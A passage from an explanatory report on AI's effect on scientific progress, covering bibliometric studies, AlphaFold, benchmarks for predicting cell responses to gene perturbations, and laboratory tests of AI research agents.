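| Too many interacting variables | Productivity falls fastest where most variables interact, even among fields with equally good data | Nobody seems to have made this comparison |
| Burden of knowledge | Inventors start later and form larger teams | True of US inventors |
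| Easy finds used up | New methods of searching find little | Plausible for chips, doubtful for antibiotics |
| Regulation | Costs rise mostly in human trials, and mostly in regulated fields | Fits drugs, does not explain chips |
| Incentives | Research lags where rivals can copy the results or good substitutes are cheap | Fits antibiotics and disease models |

To test the first row, researchers would need problems with similar data, funding, rules and age but different numbers of interacting variables. An even better test would be a field where scientists gained a better tool for reasoning about interactions but no new measurements. If productivity then recovered, the limits of human reasoning would be the most likely cause of the earlier decline. Single-gene diseases are the closest anyone has come to a test, but they fail as one because researchers also have better laboratory models for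 them.

Chips fit the cognitive explanation poorly. Engineers design every part of a chip and understand the physics well, yet an 18-fold rise in researchers since the early 1970s implies that research productivity fell by about 7% a year, compared with about 5% for the whole economy. A modern chip has billions of parts that affect one another, but engineers have had design software for decades that should have helped them manage this complexity, and productivity kept falling. A decline this steep can therefore happen in a technology that people understand well, though cognitive limits could still matter in biology.

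### What changed when scientists took up AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the largest study so far of AI's effect on science. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using titles and abstracts, a language model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. Most of the AI was older, such as support vector machines, a method from the 1990s for sorting data into classes.

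Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the rest. Teams that used AI were about a fifth smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists. If AI were easing the burden of knowledge, one would expect earlier leadership and smaller teams, although computer work may simply need fewer people than laboratory work.

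These comparisons can't show that AI caused the difference. Hao and colleagues matched scientists with similar early careers and the advantage remained, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause. The first figure may also be inflated because people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. Suppose AI has no effect, every paper has a 1% chance of using it, and half of scientists write one paper while the other half write five. If anyone with at least one AI paper counts as a user, users will average 4.3 papers and everyone else 3.0.

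The study's estimates have also changed a great deal. In an early preprint, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported that AI users published 67% more papers and became leaders four years sooner. The direction is probably right, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

The researchers measured breadth with a program that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. For a sample of papers, they found the central point and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. How much AI researchers used was related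 to the availability of data on their topic, but had almost nothing to do with the topic's popularity or funding.

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI is narrowing science, but they compare AI papers with other papers, which does not show that science as a whole has become narrower. Papers that share any method might cover fewer topics than papers in general. A fairer comparison would be between papers that use AI and papers that use another new technique, such as a new kind of microscope. The link with data is more informative, because it suggests that AI has so far done little to relieve the shortage of measurements. Hao and colleagues recommend building AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data.

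In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million preprints. They looked for signs in the text that an author had begun writing with a language model, then compared that author's output before and after. Output rose by about a third on the main server for physics and computing, and by more than half on those for biology and social science. They also found that AI-assisted search led readers to a wider range of earlier work. But polished prose stopped being a sign of a good paper, so reviewers lost one quick way to judge quality.

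Both studies count papers, and more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Quo Vadis?* also counts papers, reporting that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by more than a quarter in a year, to about 80,000 in 2025. That figure indicates how widely scientists use AI or write about it, but not what they found.

### More papers, slower progress

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could widen the gap between scientific production and progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, they describe a production-progress paradox: the numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially, but by several measures progress has not kept up. Producing papers faster will not help if the bottleneck is elsewhere, much as adding lanes to a highway doesn't help drivers queuing for a tollbooth. It could even do harm, because scientists would have more papers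 to read and check.

They also worry that many researchers use AI without the expertise to notice its errors. A review by Narayanan and Kapoor had already identified over 600 affected papers. A deeper worry is that AI that predicts well could let scientists put off looking for a better theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to the model, which helped a false theory survive.

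Some evidence since then supports them. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science, says that the human effort needed to check AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive. Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* cites a study of over 2,000 college admissions essays, in which each extra essay by a person added more new ideas to the pool than each extra essay by AI, and the gap widened as the pool grew. However, admissions essays are very different from science, and a laboratory can check a hypothesis in ways that nobody can check an essay.

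One reader replying to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post that shared the essay, objected that the essay discusses the language models of July 2025, whereas the AI leaders it criticises were predicting what much more capable systems would do. That is a fair objection to the framing. A system that could run experiments and check its own results would ease some of the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But it would not change how universities reward scientists, which Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, considers the real problem.

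Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares AI with earlier computers, which businesses bought for years before economists could find much effect on productivity. If the comparison holds, the lack of a visible acceleration in science today is weak evidence about the 2030s. The argument is also convenient for optimists, who can use it to dismiss any disappointing figure unless they say how long the delay should last.

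### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, optimists appeared to have much better evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large American company that developed new materials. He wrote that the company had given an AI tool to teams in random order, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Random assignment would have addressed the doubt about causation that weakens Hao and colleagues' results, and the paper counted discoveries as well as publications. Newspapers and economists cited it widely.

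In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had already left the university. People still cite the 44% figure in arguments about AI and science, but it should not be treated as evidence.

### How forecasts have fared

Researchers who survey experts tend to ask what AI will be able to do, and seldom how much it will speed up science. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave a median of 8.6%, and a group of forecasters with strong records gave 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.

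Forecasts about the pace of science are harder to check. Amodei's five to ten years begin only once the AI he describes exists, so nobody can test his prediction yet. Scannell predicted in 2023 that AI would have only a modest effect on the drug industry's productivity in the near term. Approvals are still at around 50 a year, according to The Century of Biology, which fits his prediction so far. But they would look much the same even if AI had transformed the early stages of drug research in 2024, because a drug typically takes a decade or more to get from the laboratory to approval, and most of this year's new drugs come from research that began before ChatGPT.

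## Tests of AI predictions about proteins and cells

Biologists can check a prediction about a protein or a cell as soon as someone has done the experiment, which takes much less time than testing a new drug. AI can accurately predict the shapes of most proteins, a problem that had been open for more than 50 years. But when biologists switch off a gene in a cell, AI often predicts the result no better than simple arithmetic does. Proteins and cells both consist of many interacting parts, so the number of parts can't fully explain why AI does better on one task than the other.

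### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AI has tackled one part of the protein-folding problem, predicting the final shape from the order of the amino acids.

A computer can't find a protein's shape by checking every possibility. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions relative to the one before it, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need more than 10²⁸ years. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that real proteins can't pass through every shape either, since many fold in less than a second. Their folding is guided by forces between the amino acids.

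Researchers first tried to calculate those forces. According to *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear by around 2010 that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy, and researchers had begun to look for clues in evolution. For example, a positively charged amino acid may hold a protein together by touching a negatively charged one. If a mutation reverses one of the charges, the protein may lose its shape unless a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, even if they are far apart along the chain. By comparing enough related proteins, researchers can work out which positions touch without calculating any forces.

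### How AlphaFold 2 works

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the program that Google DeepMind built around this clue. It makes a prediction in five steps:

1. It searches databases for proteins with similar sequences and lines them up in a table, with one protein per row and matching amino acids in the same column. One of the databases covers 2.2 billion sequences.
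2. It looks up the known structures of a few related proteins, if there are any, to use as templates.
3. A neural network called the Evoformer works on two tables at once. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each table helps to update the other. The network also considers amino acids in threes, because distances have to fit together in space. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
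4. A second network turns the table of pairs into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and turns them into place.
5. The program feeds the result back through both networks several times, and estimates how reliable each part of the final structure is.

Jumper and colleagues trained the networks on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. It covers about 100,000 different proteins, and determining a single structure can take months or years. To get more training data, they used a trained version of the program to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. They kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained the final version on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

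AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a protein structure prediction contest held every two years. The organisers ask for predictions of structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet released, so nobody can fit a program to the answers. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8. This measure ignores the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that on the contest's own summed score, AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* counts two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions for single-domain proteins as accurate at the atomic level. Outside the contest, its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains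 with no close relative among the training structures.

This is strong evidence that AI can handle a system with many interactions far better than people and their earlier software could. But AlphaFold 2 still relies on the evolutionary record. Its accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues reran the same networks on the CASP14 proteins without two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, and average accuracy fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few.

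### Complexes, drugs, moving parts and new designs

AlphaFold 2 was also weak on proteins whose shape depends mostly on the other proteins they touch. AlphaFold2-Multimer, an extension for groups of proteins, produced good models in many cases. In 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3, whose predictions can also include DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

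Drug binding is a demanding test because chemists often care about molecules unlike any in the training data. In 2025, researchers in Basel tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all released after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell steeply as the structures became less like those in the training data, and the researchers concluded that the programs had largely memorised how molecules bind. In another test that year, researchers changed the amino acids lining a protein's binding pocket so that a molecule should no longer bind there, but the programs often placed it there anyway. Newer programs may generalise better, but only a test on equally unfamiliar molecules would show whether they do. Predicting how tightly a drug binds is a separate problem. According to its developers, Boltz-2, a 2025 program from MIT,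 comes close to the accuracy of the best physics simulations and runs about a thousand times faster.

Many proteins work by moving, and the Protein Data Bank is less useful for predicting their movements. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the data bank, so it tends to give one shape for a protein that switches between several. BioEmu, which Microsoft published in 2025, generates a range of shapes. Its developers trained it partly on physics simulations because laboratories have recorded far fewer movements than still structures.

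Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. It starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that would produce it. RFdiffusion, a 2023 program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with randomly placed amino acids and gradually removes the randomness until they form a plausible backbone. A second program picks a sequence that should fold into that backbone, and researchers can use AlphaFold 2 to check whether it would. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. Design is easier than prediction in one way, because designers can discard difficult candidates, while biologists have to study the proteins found in nature. But researchers still have to test a design in the laboratory to find out whether it works.

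### Predicting how a cell responds

Biologists study how the genes in a cell affect one another's activity by making deliberate changes, called perturbations, such as switching off a gene. In a method called Perturb-seq, they use CRISPR to switch off or turn up different genes in a large pool of cells. They then measure the activity of nearly all the genes in each cell and compare it with that of unperturbed cells.

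The task is to predict the result of such an experiment without running it. An accurate model would be very useful, because nobody can test every combination of genes in every type of cell. In different versions of the task, the model must predict the effect of perturbing two genes together when its training data only include each one perturbed alone, the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in the training data, or the effect of a known perturbation in a new type of cell.

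Here is an invented example of the first version. A biologist measures the activity of gene R on a log scale, where each step up means a doubling. R's activity is 5 in untouched cells, 7 when she turns up gene A, and 8 when she turns up gene B. The additive baseline predicts that the two effects will simply add up:

prediction = (A alone) + (B alone) − (untouched) = 7 + 8 − 5 = 10

She subtracts 5 because both measurements already include R's normal activity. Whatever remains after she compares this prediction with the experiment is the interaction:

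| R's activity with both genes turned up | Change from untouched | Interaction | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | 0 | None |
| 8 | +3 | −2 | Buffering |
| 12 | +7 | +2 | Synergistic |
| 4 | −1 | −6 | Opposite |

The additive baseline cannot predict interactions between genes, by construction. If those interactions matter much, a model that has learned how genes work together should easily beat it.

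Whether A and B interact can depend on the scale. In counts, R's activity is 32 in untouched cells, 128 with A and 256 with B. Adding the two effects in counts predicts 352 with both, but adding them on the log scale predicts 1,024. A result of 352 would therefore mean no interaction in counts but strong buffering on the log scale.

### Deep models against simple sums

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with simple linear baselines. Five of the models were foundation models, which their developers had first trained on huge general collections of cell data. The test used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the models further on the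 results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which was given no data on pairs. The additive baseline can't predict interactions, but the models were no better at finding them than a second baseline that always predicts no change from untouched cells. This second baseline implies a buffering interaction wherever the separate effects are large. The deep models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were seldom correct.

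Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested some of the models on genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that predicts the average response to all the perturbations in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line. Training on millions of unperturbed cells helped only slightly, and how genes vary together in such cells may not reveal what happens when one is perturbed.

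Earlier claims of success were often based on weaker comparisons. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024) tested their model on perturbations of single genes not seen in training. They compared it with another deep-learning model, a baseline that predicts no change, and a method that passes effects along an inferred network of genes. They did not compare it with the average response, which turned out to be harder to beat.

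Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cell lines that differ from healthy tissue, but they asked the models' developers to review their code.

### Whether the scores were to blame

The replies mostly concern how to score a prediction. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that common scores reward a model for giving nearly the same answer to every perturbation. Suppose that switching off a gene changes the activity of 10 genes by 2 units each and leaves 990 others alone. A model that always predicts no change has a total squared error of 10 × 2², or 40. A second model that finds all 10 affected genes but is off by 0.3 on each of the 1,000 scores worse, with a total of 1,000 × 0.3², or 90.

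Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, looked for scores without this fault. They checked whether each score could distinguish a prediction based on a duplicate of the data, which should do well, from uninformative predictions, which should do badly. They examined 13 scores on 14 datasets, and several common ones often failed. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes beat the additive one.

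Other researchers found a different fault in the scores, one that makes weak models look good. Perturbed cells often differ from untouched cells in the same general way, whichever gene has changed, perhaps because they are stressed or growing slowly. A model can score well by predicting this shared response without predicting any effect specific to the gene. *Systema* tested three well-known deep-learning models on ten datasets and found that simple averages performed about as well. One remedy is to measure each response against the average perturbed cell instead of the untouched one (EMBL 2025, workshop slides).

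Better scoring methods have not settled whether deep models outperform simple ones. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines* also calibrated its scores, on seven datasets, and found that deep models often still failed to beat simple linear ones by a meaningful amount. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) set their rules for success before seeing any test data, then tested whether three foundation models helped predict how strongly a cell responds. The best improved on a good simple method by at most about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the other two did worse than the simple method. But the test measured only the size of the overall response, so it gives little evidence about how well the models predict which genes respond.

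### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has tried to do for cells what CASP did for proteins. Its model, State, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal Cell in 2026. The developers trained it on data from more than 100 million perturbed cells. *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* reports that, on large datasets, the model improved the ability to distinguish the effects of different perturbations by more than 30%.

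For its first Virtual Cell Challenge, in 2025, the Arc Institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after switching off 300 genes. It gave more than 1,200 teams some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models improved at telling perturbations apart and at finding affected genes, but did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every score. Almost all did worse than the baseline at predicting activity across all genes. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, including how often each gene had responded in the training data, because it found that AI alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines. A participant's account, *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, reports that a very light model trained in minutes came 14th.

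The contest also showed how easily people can exploit a score. One score measured whether each prediction was closer to its own experimental result than to the others. The third-place team showed that scaling up the predicted changes could raise this score without revealing anything new about the cell.

The 2026 contest is harder. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that Arc supplies measurements of six unperturbed cell lines and a list of genes to switch off, but no perturbation data from those lines. Teams can train on any other data. Biologists most need predictions of this kind, since many diseased or rare cells are difficult to experiment on. The final ranking combines six scores. Arc set a 5 November deadline for final entries and planned to announce the winners later that month.

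### Newer tests on unfamiliar genes and cells

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, and found that a model can score highly and still make serious errors. In one test on unfamiliar blood donors, all nine had correlations above 0.9 between the predicted and observed changes, but only about 35% of the 50 genes that each model expected to change most were among the 50 that did. This overlap was below 20% for every model on new pairs of genes, even when the model had seen both genes perturbed separately or in other pairs. With unfamiliar drugs, two of the better models got the direction of change right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than a third of the real size.

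They also found that adding training data can make predictions worse. Adding one earlier experiment improved predictions on all six reported measures, while adding another from the same laboratory made all six worse. Adjusting for differences between laboratories raised the share of changes predicted in the right direction from 57% to between 61% and 63%.

In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the score of the average response from each model's score, so that only predictions specific to the gene would count. In one human retinal cell line, the best simple learned method beat the average by 2.31 percentage points, which means it got the direction right for about two more of the 100 most affected genes. This small gain held up across repeated tests and grew with more training data. A second dataset showed essentially no gain, and the result in a third was too uncertain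 to show whether there was one. Huang and colleagues also shuffled the gene labels on some predictions and found that two common scores stayed exactly the same, so those scores don't measure whether a model has identified the right genes.

The latest result, from November 2026, again favours simple models. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) presents BiPert, a linear model that represents each perturbation as a short list of numbers and learns how each cell line responds. Across four cell lines, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured effects, compared with 0.38 for the previous linear method, and it also beat State. But BiPert had data on 80% of the perturbations in each new line, so this was easier than Arc's 2026 task. With only ten measured perturbations, a special version reached 0.36, compared with 0.32 for averaging the effects seen in other lines.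 A deep model that also used outside knowledge about genes scored 0.48, slightly ahead of BiPert.

Sharma and Zelezniak also tested the reverse task, in which a method sees the changed cells and has to name the gene that someone switched off. They compared their linear method with ExPert, the best deep network for the job. This is how often the right gene was among each method's first ten guesses, out of 1,157 candidates:

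| Test cells | ExPert (deep) | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| New cell line | 43% | 54% |
| New donor | 26% | 38% |
| Known donor, new condition | 75% | 44% |

The deep network performed much better when its training data included cells from the same donor, and worse when everything was new. A laboratory filling gaps in a well-studied system might therefore choose a different method from a laboratory exploring an unfamiliar tissue.

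The strongest claim on each side now looks wrong. Deep models can learn something specific about a perturbation, and some of the scores that made them look useless were poor measures. But their advantage over simple methods is small or absent in many fair tests, and tends to shrink where a prediction would be most valuable. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, describes the question as unresolved. To win convincingly, a deep model would have to beat the best linear one in several new cell types, on scores that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

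### Why proteins were easier

By a rough estimate, State and AlphaFold 2 had similar numbers of training examples, so that number does not explain the difference. In Arc's first contest, each measured response came from about 1,000 cells. At that rate, the 100 million cells used to train State would give about 100,000 responses, roughly the number of different proteins in the Protein Data Bank, on which AlphaFold 2 was trained. But AlphaFold 2 could also use billions of sequences produced by evolution, which contain evidence of which changes a protein can survive. Nobody has found comparable evidence of how cells respond when a gene fails.

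The measurements are also less repeatable. Sharma and Zelezniak looked at an experiment that used CRISPR to increase the activity of 1,833 genes, with several different guide molecules directing CRISPR to each gene. They checked whether the effect of some of a gene's guides was distinctive enough to identify the gene from the effect of its other guides. For 1,720 of the genes, the effect was not distinctive enough in either of two cell types. Some of those genes may do very little in those cells, but no model can predict a response that a second measurement doesn't reproduce. Better instruments and more cells would help make the measurements repeatable, which a better network could not do.

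The argument that people are held back by too many interactions leaves out whether what a model learns about one interaction applies to others. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 amino acid pairs, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins this size well. The same geometry and chemistry govern every protein, so what a network learns from one applies to the next. Human genes form about 200 million pairs, but the experiment whose data Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used had measured only 124. What a model learns about one pair of genes may not apply to another pair, or to the same pair in a different tissue.

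Interactions were also rare in that experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs and detected an interaction in 5,035 of the 124,000 cases, or about 4%. In the rest, adding the separate effects was good enough. This is partly why the additive baseline is so hard to beat, and it weakens the claim that biology is too complex for simple reasoning. It doesn't refute that claim, because the measurements were noisy enough to hide small interactions, nobody tested groups of three or more genes, and the 4% may include the cases that matter most for disease.

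CASP had a clear definition of success. The distance between predicted and real atoms is easy to measure, and a program that keeps it small across the whole protein has produced a structure biologists can use. For cells, researchers still disagree about whether to score predictions on the right genes, the direction of change, the size of change or the average, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Choosing a good measure depends more on thought than on laboratory work, so more intelligent AI might help with it soon.

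These tests also provide less evidence about AGI than they may seem to. They compare particular kinds of network, whereas an AI that did the work of a scientist could also try a linear model, keep whichever predicted better, and request the most useful new data. Sharma and Zelezniak themselves used AI assistants in their analysis.

### Prediction and explanation

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds. Its networks produce a series of intermediate structures, but these are steps in a calculation, and there is no evidence that the real chain passes through them. In some cases the program correctly predicts the shape of a protein that can fold only around an iron-containing molecule called haem, even though the haem is not part of its input, because it has learned from the archive what such proteins look like. Biologists can still use the predicted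 shape to see where a mutation lies or which surfaces another molecule might reach. Jumper and colleagues report that laboratories were already using predictions to interpret their own X-ray and microscope data.

A predicted list of gene activities is harder to use in this way. Suppose that switching off gene A always silences gene C. A might act on C directly or through a third gene, B. A model could predict C's silence perfectly without distinguishing these cases. But a drug that keeps B active would restore C's activity only if A acts through B, so a biologist choosing a drug needs to know which is true. The review *Virtual cells* also notes that matching the end state does not identify the path or mechanism that led to it.

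Models built to predict the effects of perturbations can do poorly at the reverse task, naming the gene behind an observed change. ExPert's developers adapted three such models to this task and tested them on new cell lines. The right gene was among the first ten guesses between 1% and 6% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Even a correct guess identifies only where the change began. To learn how it spread to the rest of the cell, a biologist would still have to block the steps in between and see which ones matter.

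## Laboratory tests of hypotheses and designs proposed by AI

Since early 2025, companies and universities have built AI systems that do parts of the research cycle in biology, in which a scientist proposes an explanation, tests it, and revises it if the test fails. Most of these systems are groups of agents, which are language models that use software tools and work through many steps without further instructions. Their developers have tested some of the systems' suggestions in laboratories, and some of the drugs, proteins and explanations held up. But people chose the problem each time and did much of the physical work, and the tests rarely show whether a simpler method would have done as well.

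### Who does each step

| Step | What AI systems now do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Pick out promising leads within a field | Name the field, disease or target |
| Propose hypotheses | Search the literature and suggest explanations, drugs or designs | Supply background and examples |
| Choose which to test | Rank the suggestions, sometimes by having agents debate them | Usually make the final choice |
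| Run the experiment | Direct robots, in the few laboratories that have them | Prepare materials, handle samples and fix problems |
| Analyse the results | Write and run the software | Check for faulty measurements |
| Revise and repeat | Suggest the next round | Decide when to stop and what the result means |

Machines could carry out the whole cycle of proposing and testing hypotheses before language models existed. By 2009, King's robot scientist Adam had proposed which yeast genes encode certain enzymes and run experiments to test those proposals. But its builders had given it a formal model of yeast and one kind of question to investigate, whereas the newer systems accept almost any question in plain English.

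### Google's AI co-scientist

The AI co-scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist has written. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, others look for flaws, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks the ideas. The system then combines or rewrites the best ones. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes three laboratory tests.

José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London tested the co-scientist on a question whose answer they had not yet published. They study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells. These shells have no tails of their own, and a virus needs a tail to inject its DNA, so it was unclear how the same pieces had reached several species of bacteria. After years of experiments, the researchers had concluded that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that each kind of tail gives access to different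 bacteria. They gave the co-scientist the question and some background, and two days later it ranked that answer first.

The group had already published part of the answer in 2023, in a paper with evidence that the shells steal tails from viruses, and they included that paper in the background they gave the system. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had been published and that the system had put them together. He and his colleagues also report that it did better on the question than other language models. Nobody picked this answer out of a long list afterwards, but the researchers had chosen a question they knew had an answer. Using the system at the start might have saved them some wrong turns, but they would still have needed the experiments that proved the answer right.

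Gary Peltz at Stanford tested whether five existing drugs would reduce fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, in liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Three came from the AI co-scientist's suggestions, and Peltz chose the other two himself. Two of the co-scientist's three worked, and neither of Peltz's did. This is weak evidence, because three drugs picked at random from the five would include both effective ones 30% of the time. Another researcher told New Scientist that drugs of these kinds were already known to reduce scarring.

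In the third test, cancer specialists helped narrow the system's suggestions for treating an aggressive leukaemia to five existing drugs, three of which slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Many cancer drugs do that, so the result would be more informative if it were compared with results for randomly chosen cancer drugs.

### Robin and the Virtual Lab

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, an AI system that proposes hypotheses and experiments and analyses the results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested a first batch, and one drug worked. Robin analysed the data, asked for an experiment on which genes that drug had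 affected, and proposed a second batch. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months.

The proposed use of ripasudil was new but close to published work. Other researchers had already tried drugs of the same family against the wet form of the disease in animals. A laboratory could also have tested a collection of approved drugs on the same cells, and would probably have found ripasudil if the collection included it. Robin's advantage would then be that it needed far fewer tests. To show this, FutureHouse would have to compare Robin's list with a specialist's list or a random one. The tests also used cells in a dish, so they do not show whether the drug would help patients.

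*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes an attempt to adapt four known nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to newer variants of the coronavirus using the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents from James Zou's group at Stanford. One agent acted as head of the laboratory and set the agenda, several specialist agents answered, and a critic looked for errors. *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists* (Zou) shows that the agents could also hold meetings in parallel. The agents chose three existing protein-modelling programs and used them to design 92 modified nanobodies. Researchers could make over 90% of these in usable form, and two bound a newer variant better than the unmodified nanobodies did while still binding the original virus.

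*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the work, puts the human share of the written content at about 1%. That understates the human role, since a single sentence can set the project's goal, and people did all the laboratory work. The designs were new, but they were modifications of known nanobodies made with standard tools. All the agents ran on the same language model with different instructions, although Swanson told The Stanford Daily, in *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*, that making the system think from different perspectives gives better information. Testing random mutants for comparison, or 92 designs by one protein engineer using the same programs, would show how much the agents' meetings added.

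### Automated laboratories

In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had let GPT-5 direct experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein in cell extracts, without living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed about 36,000 mixtures, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. The cost per gram fell by 40%, from $698 for the best earlier method to $422. People still prepared and loaded the materials and improved some of the procedures.

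The best mixtures were new, but automated laboratories already used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses each new test based on the results so far. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes several such laboratories. SAMPLE designs proteins, makes them, and uses the measurements to choose the next designs. Clio refines the liquids used in batteries. CAMEO sometimes chooses a measurement because it will reveal more about a material, even if another sample looks more promising.

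An ordinary optimiser with the same robots and 36,000 tests might have done as well as GPT-5. The comparison with an earlier record can't rule this out, because it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of running so many tests. Human selection mattered less here than in the other cases, since the mixtures were ranked by measured yield and cost. But the experiment used only one protein, which is unusually easy to measure because it glows.

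A more informative comparison comes from Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, in which two versions of its AI model Claude used specialist programs to design proteins that would stick to 15 chosen targets. Outside companies then made and tested the proteins. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, the designs worked for 14 of the targets, with overall success rates of 26.7% and 22.6% for the two versions. In many cases they improved on the results of design competitions for the same targets. Success on individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so a test on only one target could have greatly understated or overstated the system's ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the results are self-reported and have not been externally peer reviewed. The project also had a large computing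 budget, which makes the comparison with competition entrants less even.

Adaptyv Bio, which did some of the testing, expects future systems to combine a general model for planning, specialist programs for design, and automated laboratories for measurement. Few laboratories have all three. Robots are much better at repeating one procedure thousands of times than at doing something once, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that they are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

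### A virtual company and 55,984 old trials

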